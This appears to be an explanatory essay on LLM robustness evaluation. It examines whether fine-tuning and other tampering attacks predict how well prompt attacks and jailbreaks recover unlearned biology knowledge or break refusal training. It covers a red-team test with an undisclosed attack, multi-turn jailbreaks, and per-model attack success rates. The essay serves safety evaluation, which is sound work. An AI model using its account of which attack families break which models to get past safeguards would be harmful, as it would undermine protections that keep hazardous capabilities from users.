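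Weighting the checkpoints by how much knowledge they have lost, roughly as Che and colleagues did, lowers this correlation to 0.46, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the stage of training isn't the whole explanation. All 11 attacks faced the same checkpoints, so if the attacks differed only in overall strength, they should have correlated about equally well. But attacks with similar methods correlated more closely, and the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks in particular behaved differently from the rest. The stage of training could produce this pattern only if the attacks responded to it differently, in which case the results reflect differences between the attacks as well as between the checkpoints.

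At the best checkpoints, however, the best input-space attack raised accuracy by only one or two points for five of the eight methods. WMDP-Bio has about 1,300 questions, so an accuracy near 26% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A rise of one or two points could easily be luck, especially when it is the best of five attempts. Input-space attacks barely worked on these five models, so these results provide little evidence about which attacks succeed on the same models. The high correlations must come mostly from the other three methods or from earlier checkpoints.

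Comparing the attacks at one checkpoint per method, or only between models with similar unlearning scores, would better separate the two explanations. Outsiders can try this because Che and colleagues have published the evaluation results for their 64 models, but with only eight methods the answer would be imprecise. Because the correlations are high, a developer monitoring a single training run could probably use one input-space attack to track the success of the others. There is much less evidence about differences between methods, which a developer would need to choose between finished models.

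### An upper estimate for 64 of 65 models

Adversarial fine-tuning was a poor guide to how the models ranked under input-space attacks, but it was nearly always stronger. For each model, Che and colleagues took the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks and compared it with the best of the five input-space attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. On this evidence, it provides a conservative estimate of what an attacker can achieve with prompts. (The paper's introduction describes this as overestimating a model's robustness, but fine-tuning overestimates its vulnerability.)

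The estimate also took little compute. Fine-tuning took at most a few dozen steps, whereas the gradient-guided searches required running the model thousands of times.

For most models, however, the estimate was far too high. Across the eight best checkpoints, the best tampering attack raised accuracy by an average of 34 points and the best input-space attack by 4.5. For representation rerouting, the figures were 40 and 2. Suppose a developer released only models on which no attack could raise accuracy by more than 20 points. All eight would pass if she tested them with these input-space attacks, but only the TAR model, which can barely write, would pass if she used tampering attacks as a conservative estimate.

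The size of the estimate also wouldn't help her choose between the models, because the correlation depends too heavily on two of them. In the table, the best input-space and best tampering results have a correlation of 0.41. This falls to 0.33 if we leave out the TAR model, which gets very little weight in the researchers' analysis. If we also leave out ELM, which had the largest rise under both kinds of attack, it becomes −0.62.

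The fine-tuning results can be right despite this gap, because they test whether the knowledge is still in the model. Even a single update to the weights raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update is very unlikely to teach a model the answers to a large part of a biology exam, so most of the knowledge was probably still there and the methods had only made it hard to reach. A developer who publishes the weights should therefore assume that users can recover it. For a developer who offers the model only through a chat window, the results show that a future prompt might recover the knowledge, but not how likely that is.

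The success on 64 of 65 models is also weaker evidence than it would be if the models were unrelated. If fine-tuning can easily restore knowledge in a method's seventh checkpoint, it probably can in the eighth too. For judging how well the estimate would hold for a new unlearning method, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 65.

Fine-tuning may also fail to give an upper estimate of how well input-space attacks work on models that have lost little or no knowledge. On the untreated Llama model, which was not one of the 65, the best input-space attack raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it to only 71%. Fine-tuning had no suppressed knowledge to restore, but a prompt could still help the model use what it knew better. The result for 64 of the 65 models therefore needs further tests before it can be extended to ordinary models.

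Finally, the estimate is an upper limit only for the input-space attacks in the experiment, which were restricted to a single message and had to use the same text for every question. For the gradient-guided attacks, the researchers generally reported the average of several runs rather than the best one. An attacker with more time, who could tailor each prompt and keep the most successful, might do better. The choice of fine-tuning attack also matters. LoRA and full fine-tuning did well on different models, so an evaluator who ran only one would have a weaker estimate. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit, standardizes a set of benign and adversarial tampering attacks, which should make such choices easier to compare across studies.

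### Predicting the strongest prompt

An evaluator may want a best guess instead of an upper limit. She will usually have some input-space attacks already, so tampering helps her only if it improves on the prediction she could make without it. Che and colleagues tested this with linear regressions, which predict one result from a weighted sum of several attacks' results, with the weights fitted to the data.

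The regressions predicted the worst case for each model, meaning the success of whichever input-space attack worked best on it. These tests used six input-space attacks, the five published ones and the undisclosed one from the UK AI Security Institute. Each regression was fitted to models from all the unlearning methods but one and tested on models from the remaining method, leaving out each method in turn. This resembles evaluating a model whose developer used an unfamiliar technique. It also prevents the regression from learning about a checkpoint from its neighbours in the same training run.

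The researchers tried every combination of three attacks as predictors. The table shows the five combinations with the lowest typical error, along with R², which measures how much better the predictions are than guessing the average of the training models. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing that average.

| Predictors | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-guided search, second language model, embedding attack | 0.0453 | 0.59 |
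| Hand-written prompt, gradient-guided search, LoRA fine-tuning | 0.0457 | 0.76 |
| Probability-guided search, gradient-guided search, LoRA fine-tuning | 0.0463 | 0.76 |
| Gradient-guided search, second language model, benign fine-tuning | 0.0469 | 0.82 |
| Hand-written prompt, embedding attack, LoRA fine-tuning | 0.0473 | 0.69 |

The typical error is almost certainly about 4.5 percentage points. The paper gives the errors as percentages, but a single question on the test changes the score by more than 0.045%, so the figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate from fine-tuning was much less accurate, averaging about 29 points too high for the best checkpoints. But 4.5 points is still a large error, because the best input-space attack on most of those checkpoints gained fewer than ten points.

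The combination with the lowest error has the lowest R² of the five because the researchers had to adjust the usual formula. They compare a regression's errors with the errors from always guessing the average rise among the models used to fit it. If that average is 4 points and the models from the omitted method all show rises of about 14, a regression that predicts 10 for each has an R² of about 0.84. Its predictions correctly show that the method is weaker than the others, but they do not distinguish between the method's checkpoints. R² can therefore be high when a whole method differs from the rest, and the average R² over methods need not rank the predictors in the same order as the average error.

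All five combinations include at least one tampering attack, which Che and colleagues see as support for testing models in different ways. By itself, this is weak evidence. With six attacks of each kind, 200 of the 220 possible combinations of three include a tampering attack, so five combinations drawn at random would all include one about 62% of the time.

A better test is whether predictions improve when tampering attacks are available. The researchers compared the best combination of input-space attacks with the best combination of attacks of any kind, excluding one input-space attack at a time from the predictors. The paper's main text reports that, with four predictors, tampering attacks increased r from 0.77 to 0.83. The symbol r usually means a correlation, but the appendix describes the results in terms of R² and gives the improvement as 0.05 to 0.1. In an ordinary regression, correlations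 of 0.77 and 0.83 correspond to R² values of 0.59 and 0.69. The gain in R² would therefore be 0.10 if the main text's figures are correlations, and 0.06 if they are really R². Both fit the appendix, so the size of the gain doesn't show which measure the main text uses.

Some of this improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from. With one input-space attack set aside, the researchers could choose four predictors from the other five in only five ways. Adding the six tampering attacks raised this to 330 ways. Because the 330 combinations include the original five, the best of them cannot do worse, and it would probably do a little better even if the tampering attacks contained no useful information. To rule this out, the researchers could have chosen the combination on some methods and measured its accuracy on others, or compared the tampering attacks with six columns of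 random numbers.

Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions when the researchers predicted the success of each input-space attack separately and averaged the results. They suggest this is because input-space attacks are so similar. If four of them have much the same success on a model, the fifth probably will too, so fine-tuning adds little to what the evaluator already knows. The strongest attack on a model is more likely to differ from the others. Three weak prompts might all fail on a model that a fourth can break, but they would also fail on a model that had really lost the knowledge. A tampering attack could distinguish the two models by showing that one still has knowledge that an unusual prompt could recover.

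The explanation is plausible, and the difference between the two results partly supports it. If the researchers selected the combinations in the same way both times, having more predictors to choose from should have helped with the average as well as the worst case. But they offer the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test the mechanism directly.

The researchers also think the experiment may understate tampering's value as a predictor. The two most effective input-space attacks both used gradients and had a correlation of 0.88, so when the researchers withheld one as a predictor, the other could largely replace it. A new attack might not be this similar to any attack the evaluator already knows. The known input-space attacks would then predict it less well, and tampering might add more. But tampering might also predict the new attack less well, and experiments on published attacks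 this similar to one another cannot show which would happen.

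## What happened when the attack was known only to the red team?

For their strictest test, Che and colleagues split their own team in two. The authors affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) were the red team and supplied an attack that the Institute had not published. The other authors were the blue team and had no access to the attack. Two of the paper's 15 authors list the Institute among their affiliations.

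The researchers ran the attack on the same 65 unlearned models, using the same data and general approach as for the published input-space attacks. The paper sometimes refers to the Institute's "attacks", but treats them as one in its regressions. Sharing the procedure rules out some uninteresting reasons for a difference in results, such as the red team having seen more of the exam questions. It may also have weakened the attack, as it probably weakened some of the published ones, because the same text had to be used for every question.

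The split hid from the blue team what it was trying to predict. The blue team therefore couldn't favour a tampering attack because it resembled the Institute's method, or adjust the attack's settings until the results matched. The red team had no such restriction, since its members were co-authors of the whole study.

Nobody was trying to make the models withstand the Institute's attacks. The experiment therefore tests a predictor, and provides little evidence about how well a developer would do if it knew a secret attack was coming and prepared for it.

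Che and colleagues do not mention recording a forecast before they saw the results, but their findings on published attacks can serve as an informal one. The success of four milder kinds of tampering (embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning) had correlated with the success of published prompts, and adversarial fine-tuning had almost always done at least as well as the best of those prompts. If hidden attacks behave like published ones, both findings should hold for the Institute's attacks.

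### Weaker correlations and more exceptions

The correlations were weaker for the hidden attack than for the published attacks. Of the four milder kinds of tampering, Che and colleagues name only pruning and benign fine-tuning as still correlating with the hidden attack's success at a p-value near zero.

A correlation can be modest even when its p-value is near zero. Among 65 independent models, a correlation coefficient of 0.4 would have a p-value of about 0.001, but a linear fit would explain only 16% of the variation in the hidden attack's success. An evaluator could be confident that the two attacks' success was related and still make poor predictions for individual models.

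Fine-tuning did at least as well as the hidden attack on 60 of the 65 models, so its success was a conservative estimate of the hidden attack's success on those models. It had done at least as well as the best of the five published attacks on 64 models. The hidden attack therefore produced more exceptions, even though matching one attack was apparently easier than matching the best of five.

Even so, four extra exceptions are not many. The two comparisons differ only on the models that are exceptions in one but not the other. If the original exception is among the five new ones, there are four such models, and on all four only the hidden attack beat fine-tuning. If both kinds of attack were equally likely to beat fine-tuning, a split at least that uneven would still happen 12.5% of the time. If the original exception is a different model, the split is five to one, and the chance is about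 22%. These figures treat the models as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

How reassuring the count of 60 is also depends on which five models were the exceptions. It would be reassuring if they were early checkpoints, which, like the untreated Llama model, had little suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. If they were the later checkpoints of a single method, the estimate would have failed for one method in eight, and the estimate's success on the other methods would not protect a developer using that one.

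The size of the shortfall also matters. If a hidden attack beats fine-tuning by one percentage point, the difference may be luck, because the exam score has a standard error of more than a point. A lead of 20 points would mean the estimate had missed a serious weakness.

The Institute's results helped determine the values that Che and colleagues fitted their regressions to predict for the strongest prompt, so those regressions are not another blind test.

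### A different biology exam

The Institute's attack was new to the blue team, but its success was still measured on WMDP-Bio. Che and colleagues also tested the models on a separate dual-use biology evaluation from the Institute. Scores on the two evaluations correlated at 0.64, so WMDP-Bio scores account for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the other scores.

The researchers had to account for this overlap before they could see what tampering success revealed beyond the original WMDP-Bio score. Suppose one checkpoint still scores 65% on WMDP-Bio and another has fallen to 26%. Tampering might raise the first by only 3 points, because it has little left to recover, and the second by 40. The first will probably do better on the Institute's exam. Tampering success would then correlate negatively with scores on that exam, even if it gave the evaluator no information beyond the original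 WMDP-Bio score.

They therefore fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Institute's exam from its WMDP-Bio score. The residual is the real score minus the prediction, so a model that scores 47% when the line predicts 40% has a residual of 7 points. They then tried to predict the residuals from how far each tampering attack had raised the WMDP-Bio score.

Most of the tampering attacks correlated only weakly with the residuals, though pruning and benign fine-tuning were again exceptions. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks, but not necessarily about new tasks. A measurement of how easily biology knowledge returns on one exam may not hold for another, even in the same subject.

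However, the predicted outcome changed along with the exam. With the hidden attack, the blue team predicted how far an attack would raise a score. Here the paper describes the outcome as the models' performance on the Institute's evaluation and doesn't mention a rise under attack. A closer comparison would run a hidden attack on both exams and check whether tampering results from one predicted the rise on the other. Tampering results might predict that rise better or worse than they predict residuals.

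Residuals are also hard to predict because they contain the measurement errors of both exams. If half the variance in the residuals were error, an attack that perfectly predicted the other half would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the residuals, and a moderately good predictor could easily look useless.

The repeated success of pruning and benign fine-tuning is a good reason to include them in the next experiment, but it is only weak confirmation. Six tampering attacks form 15 possible pairs, so if two attacks had stood out by chance in each test, there would have been a 1 in 15 chance of getting the same pair both times. But the two tests used the same models and the same tampering results, and pruning and benign fine-tuning behave much alike, so whatever favoured one of them would probably have favoured the other.

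### Nine models that refuse, and one that does not

Che and colleagues repeated the study with jailbreaks, using nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests. These included the original model, several versions with extra refusal training, and versions hardened by representation rerouting, by latent adversarial training (which attacks the model's activations during training) and by TAR. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with any request.

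The team now measured success by the rise in compliance with harmful requests, as scored by an automated grader called StrongREJECT. They used the same eleven types of attack, which each rely on a single message, and added Cascade, the undisclosed multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The table gives results for three of the nine models. Rises are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model complied less after the attack.

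| Model | Compliance before attack (%) | Rise, best published input-space attack | Rise, better adversarial fine-tuning attack | Rise, Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 0 | 9 | 21 | 43 |
| TAR | 8 | 5 | 26 | 38 |
| Uncensored | 90 | 7 | −11 | 10 |

On all eight models with refusal training, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best published input-space attack. It did worse only on the uncensored model, which Che and colleagues point out was, unlike the others, never meant to resist jailbreaks. Their explanation is reasonable and matches the result for the untreated model in the unlearning experiments. Neither model had a safeguard for fine-tuning to remove, so a developer should not rely on fine-tuning for an upper estimate of input-space attack success on a model without safeguards.

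On the model with latent adversarial training, compliance reached 21% under fine-tuning and 43% under Cascade, the hidden attack. An evaluator who had taken the fine-tuning result as the worst case would have underestimated Cascade's success by about half.

Che and colleagues attribute this to Cascade being a state-of-the-art, multi-turn attack. After tampering with a model, they made each harmful request only once, so their estimate left out anything an attacker could gain by continuing the conversation. The fine-tuning was also brief and used a few dozen examples at most. A longer run or a multi-turn attack on the fine-tuned model might have raised compliance further. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular upper estimate than against using tampering to obtain one. But an evaluator facing a hidden attack can't know in advance how much tampering will be enough,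 and a reasonable amount was too little in this case.

The correlations showed the opposite pattern. Che and colleagues found no clear relation between tampering attacks and the published input-space attacks, and attributed this to having only nine models. But they write that tampering attacks "correlate well" with Cascade on the same nine models.

One possible reason is that the published prompts hardly worked. On the first two models in the table, the best of the five raised compliance by only 9 and 5 points. When an attack fails on nearly every model, the small differences between models are mostly noise, and no predictor can do well. Cascade succeeded often enough to separate the models. If this explanation is right, the hidden attack was easier to predict because it was stronger, which would help evaluators, who worry most about strong attacks.

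The uncensored model may also explain the correlation. It complied with 90% of requests before any attack, so no attack could add more than 10 points, and tampering made it comply less. Its results were therefore low for both Cascade and tampering. Across the three models in the table, the correlation between the better fine-tuning attack and Cascade is 0.96. Without the uncensored model, the relation is reversed, because of the two remaining models, TAR was more vulnerable to fine-tuning but less vulnerable to Cascade. Two models are too few to establish anything about the other six, but the example shows how much one unusual model can contribute to a correlation. For a developer, the relevant correlation is the one among the eight models with refusal training.

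Nine models would leave a wide margin of error even without this problem. If the true sample correlation with Cascade were as high as 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.29, which would be almost useless for prediction, to 0.96.

The uncensored model also makes it harder to tell whether the jailbreak results repeat the finding from unlearning. Three principal components explained 96% of the variation in jailbreak success, compared with 89% for the unlearned models. But two of the tampering attacks reduced the uncensored model's compliance by 77 and 79 points, far more than any attack could have reduced the compliance of a model that rarely complied to begin with. One extreme model adds a lot of variation in a single direction, which one component can capture. The 96% may therefore mainly reflect how much one of the nine models differed from the rest.

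### How many models are 65 models?

The 65 models in the unlearning experiments provide less independent data than their number suggests, because 64 of them are checkpoints from eight training runs. Che and colleagues therefore use their p-values only for "geometric intuition". Using related checkpoints can greatly affect a correlation.

Suppose that benign fine-tuning and a hidden attack correlate at 0.6 (an invented figure). The usual way to find a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r with Fisher's transformation:

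z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For r = 0.6, z is 0.693. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of independent models. With 65 models the standard error is 0.127, so the 95% interval for z, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 0.444 to 0.942. These limits correspond to correlations of 0.42 and 0.74. The evaluator could be confident that the success of benign fine-tuning predicted the success of the hidden attack at least moderately well.

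If two checkpoints of the same method give nearly the same results, the second adds little to the first. A common approximation for groups of eight is:

effective number of models = 65 ÷ (1 + 7ab)

Here a is the correlation between the results of two checkpoints from the same method under the known attack, and b is the same correlation under the hidden attack. The 7 is there because each checkpoint has seven others from its own training run. The table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.6 as the checkpoints become more alike.

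| Similarity of checkpoints (a and b) | Effective number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 0.42 to 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |

In the last row, the evaluator could not rule out that the attacks were unrelated. She could not rule out an excellent prediction either.

Ten is probably somewhat pessimistic. Unlearning progressed gradually within each run, so early and late checkpoints of one method should differ considerably, which would lower a and b. But checkpoints at the same stage of different runs may be similar, and the formula doesn't account for this dependence.

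Che and colleagues weight the models by their unlearning scores when they compute correlations, which leaves even less information. If the weights are as unequal as the best checkpoints' scores, eight methods provide about as much information as 6.5 equally weighted ones.

Resampling whole methods would give a better interval. The researcher would draw eight methods at random from the eight, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlation using all the checkpoints of each method drawn, and do this thousands of times. If the correlation stayed high in nearly every draw, it would not depend on one or two methods. The interval would be rough with only eight methods, but it would reflect how many unlearning techniques the study tried.

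### Why might prediction have become weaker?

The drop in correlation may be partly due to chance, because there are so few independent models. With ten effective models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.95, which includes 0.6. Comparing two attacks on the same models is somewhat more precise than this, because some of the chance variation affects both, but chance could still explain a moderate drop.

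If the drop is real, the most worrying explanation is that the Institute's attack works by a different mechanism. The five published attacks correlated closely with one another, so a tampering attack that predicted one of them was likely to predict them all. An attack that exploited a different weakness would fall outside this group, and evaluators would have to expect the same of other new attacks. The results for pruning and benign fine-tuning only partly fit this explanation. These two had behaved most like the published input-space attacks that do not use gradients, and they still predicted the Institute's attack, which suggests that it has something in common with those attacks.

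The hidden attack may instead have been weak or its results noisy, and noise lowers the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8 and half the variance in the hidden attack's measured success is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. A weak attack's results could easily be this noisy. If its true effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the exam's sampling error alone would be about as large.

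A weak attack would not explain the additional exceptions to the conservative estimate, though, because fine-tuning should match it more easily. Noise could explain both results if neither attack achieved much on the five models that were exceptions, since chance would then decide which attack did better.

The published attacks may also have made prediction look better than it was. The blue team picked out the good predictors from six tampering attacks after seeing how each correlated with published prompts. Some of the six would have looked better than they were by luck, and their correlations would tend to fall when tested on anything new. The inventors of the unlearning methods had probably also heard of the better-known published attacks, and may have preferred designs that withstood them. If so, the published attacks would be unusually weak against these models, and fine-tuning would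 exceed them more reliably than it exceeded an attack nobody had prepared for. The drop from 64 models to 60 is in the direction we would expect if this were true.

Part of the difference may also come from how the comparison was made. In the main results for published attacks, Che and colleagues compared the effects of tampering with those of the best of five attacks on each model, but there was only one hidden attack. The best of five will usually have larger and more varied effects than a single attack, which makes it easier to predict. A fairer baseline would treat each published attack in turn as the hidden one and record how well tampering predicted it. If the result for the Institute's attack fell within the range of those five results, the difference would need no further explanation.

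The Institute could settle much of this without revealing how its attack works. The attack's average success would show whether it was weak, and the agreement between two runs on the same models would show how noisy its results were. Its correlation with each of the five published prompt attacks would show whether it belonged to the same group. If the attack was strong and consistent but had a low correlation with all five, that would be good evidence that it works by a different mechanism.

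None of these measurements would replace a second hidden attack. Another laboratory could run one on the models released by Che and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It would need to copy their tampering attacks and scoring closely for the results to be comparable. According to *TamperBench*, evaluations of tamper-resistant safeguards differ in the attacks they use, what they assume an attacker can do and how they measure success. If the laboratory changed all of these along with the hidden attack, it could not tell which change had made the prediction better or worse.

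## Does the pattern hold for other models and other attacks?

Che and colleagues tested only versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results can't show whether one attack predicts another on models that different companies trained on different data. Other researchers have tested more models and more varied attacks, including attacks on commercial models from 2026. They used published methods and hid none of them from the defender, so their studies are less strict than the test with the UK AI Security Institute's attack, but they do show how far the earlier results depend on one family of models.

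### Plain requests as a predictor

The test that takes the least compute is to send a harmful request with no attack. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) examined whether this test could predict how well a model would withstand six published attacks combined. The six attacks produced 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and they counted as successful on a request if any of its prompts worked. The study made more than seven million attempts across 33 open-weight models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

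The combined attack took about 29 minutes per request on a high-end processor, while a plain request took about a second. Beyer and colleagues also tried two other quick tests, an embedding attack and prefilling, in which the tester supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

Across six model families, plain requests and the combined attack ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The Kendall correlation was 0.83, so about 91% of the pairs of models were ranked in the same order by both tests. The other quick tests had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. But plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models so weak that the combined attack succeeded on nearly every request.

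The linear relation was much weaker. Beyer and colleagues call the Pearson correlation for plain requests "small" across model families, and it was 0.62 among versions of Llama 3. Their summary also reports a linear correlation of 0.87, probably for the embedding attack, which they found gave a better linear fit than plain requests.

Models can keep the same rank order even when a straight line fits poorly, because 727 attempts magnify tiny differences between resistant models and hide large differences between weak ones. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 727 attempts succeeds for five hypothetical models, assuming that attempts are independent and that every attempt on a given model has the same chance of success.

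| Success of a single attempt (%) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken by at least one attempt (%) | 7 | 30 | 52 | 97 | 100 |

The rank correlation between the rows is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.65. The success rates of the first and fourth models differ by half a percentage point after one attempt and by 90 points after 727 attempts. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, so the table illustrates only the shape of the relation. An evaluator who measured 0.5% on a single attempt could say which models were probably weaker, but she would need results from the full attack on other models to guess that its success rate would be near 100%.

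Small success rates are also hard to measure. If one model complies with 1% of plain requests and another with 3%, an evaluator who sends 20 requests to each will see the right order only 39% of the time. Half the time the models will tie, usually because neither complied with anything. With 300 requests each, she will get the order right about 95% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests gave the best ranking once they used 50 or more, and that the embedding attack ranked models better with fewer. They expect the number of requests needed to rise as models improve. If a model complies with one plain request in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

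A developer could use the method to choose between checkpoints. When Beyer and colleagues varied the length of safety training from 1 to 300 steps, plain requests were again the best way to rank the resulting models. But some very weak models in the collection probably raise the 0.94 figure across model families. The outcome also combines six attacks, so it gives little evidence of how well plain requests would predict the success of any one of them.

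### A low average and a severe weakness

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show the differences between individual attacks more clearly in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They built a system of language-model agents that reads jailbreak papers and writes working versions of the attacks. It reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. They then ran all 30 on ten models, using the same judge and the same set of harmful requests. The table shows the results for three of the models.

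| Model | Average success over 30 attacks (%) | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 | 50 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1 | 0 | 82 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had by far the lowest average attack success rate. Fifteen of the 30 attacks never succeeded on it, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. These two account for almost half of the sum of the model's 30 success rates, and without them its average would have been 5%. An evaluator who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would pick neither of these two 69% of the time.

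The average measures how often an attack chosen at random succeeds, but a determined attacker will use whichever attack works. If we count a request as broken when any attack succeeds, as Beyer and colleagues did, GPT-OSS-120B would score at least 82%, GPT-5.1 at least 94% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 100%. The three models would then seem almost equally unsafe, even though their averages are very different.

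Ranking the models by average also fails for the attack that matters most for GPT-OSS-120B. The five attacks in its group averaged 50.9% on GPT-5.1, for a total of 254.5 points. Two of the others contributed 94 and 90 points, which leaves at most 70.5 for this one. GPT-5.1 was therefore more resistant to this attack than GPT-OSS-120B, even though GPT-5.1's average was three times as high.

An evaluator could not have relied on a single well-known method either. An automated search that repeatedly revises its prompts never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while an attack that disguises the request succeeded 94% of the time. The same disguise attack never worked on GPT-OSS-120B and always worked on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The ranking of attack families also changed between models. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the model's answers had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared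 with 45.0% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the first family averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%.

Some of these differences may depend on which models the attacks had previously been tested on. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its published settings, and the original papers had reported results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o for at least 28 of the 30 attacks. An attack may have a success rate of zero on a newer model only because nobody has retuned it. This makes a zero less reassuring, because an attacker can retune the attack.

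*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a more stable order among three recent Anthropic models. Franco ran automated attacks for 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
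| Single persuasive rewording | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |

Fable 5 was the most resistant model to every family of attacks, and Fable 5.1 was the least resistant to the two families that Franco ran on it. The gaps between models varied widely by family. When attempts that received no reply are excluded, search succeeded on 10.1% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, while persuasion succeeded on 3.1% and 0.7%. An evaluator who used only fixed templates would have ranked these two models correctly after about 47,000 attempts on each, but would have underestimated the success rate of search by a factor of at least 50.

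Fable 5.1's rank is less certain because Franco tested it later and used a newer language model to write the attacks, so some of the jump in persuasion's success may come from better-written attacks. Results also varied by subject in ways the overall ranking doesn't show. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, and persuasion succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

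### Training the same model twice

Companies usually train a large model only once, so a red team can't tell whether a weakness comes from the training data or from chance events during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes using 150 small models of one billion parameters each.

Chang and colleagues started with 25 collections of training text. Other researchers had already pretrained three models on each collection. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The three models differed only in their seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212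 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt. They then correlated these rates across prompts for each pair of models.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt works. If its true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The measured correlation between even two identical models would therefore be below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

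They first measured how well each model's results agreed with themselves. They split its 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two sets of rates across prompts. Suppose this correlation, h, is 0.80. Since 20 answers are less noisy than ten, the reliability of the full set is higher:

reliability = 2h ÷ (1 + h) = 1.6 ÷ 1.8 = 0.89

This is the correlation to expect between two separate sets of 20 answers from the same model. Now suppose that two models, both with this reliability, correlate with each other at 0.72:

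corrected correlation = 0.72 ÷ √(0.89 × 0.89) = 0.81

The models differ, because two identical models would have had a correlation of 0.89 before the correction. But they differ less than a correlation of 0.72 suggests. The correction removes only random noise, so a judge that makes the same mistake about both models will still raise their correlation. An evaluator who has to forecast from noisy scores also can't forecast as well as the corrected correlation implies.

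The table gives the corrected correlations and two measures of whether a successful attack carries over. A prompt breaks a model "reliably" if it works at least nine times in ten. The last column covers 91 jailbreak templates, each of which Chang and colleagues paired with several harmful requests.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other (%) | The best template is the same (%) |
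|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0 | 67 |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9 | 27 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 | Not reported |

Repeating pretraining changed which prompts worked, and this effect was much larger than that of new data. Reusing the original seed hardly reduced this effect. Models from such repeats correlated at 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic grew during training. The data mattered more for how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the variation in that rate. Even so, comparing one model from each of two data collections put the collections in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

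For an evaluator who wants to know which attack is strongest, 27% is a poor result, although picking a template at random would give about 1%. A template that led another by 10 to 20 points on one model fell behind it on a model from a new run 25% of the time. An attacker loses much less, because he can use all the good templates without knowing which is best. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another from a new run with the same data, the prompts succeeded only 7% less often.

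These models are far smaller than commercial ones and share one architecture. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered its estimate of the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, results still agreed more closely between models from the same run than between models from different runs, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

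The result affects how far we can generalise from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All the models Che and colleagues tested share its single pretraining run. Their safeguards differ far more than the safety training in Chang and colleagues' pairs, and that variation may introduce differences of its own. But some of the weaknesses their attacks exploited could have arisen by chance in that run, and testing more checkpoints from it would not reveal this.

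### Which models share weaknesses?

A prompt's success on one model better predicts its success on another if the two models process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers per prompt from each model. They measured a prompt's strength by scoring the ten answers for harmful and useful content and averaging the scores.

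The comparison between models used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its activations, and two models counted as similar if their lists overlapped. Among similar models, an attack prompt's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would break the other. Among dissimilar models, it was only sometimes a good guide, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

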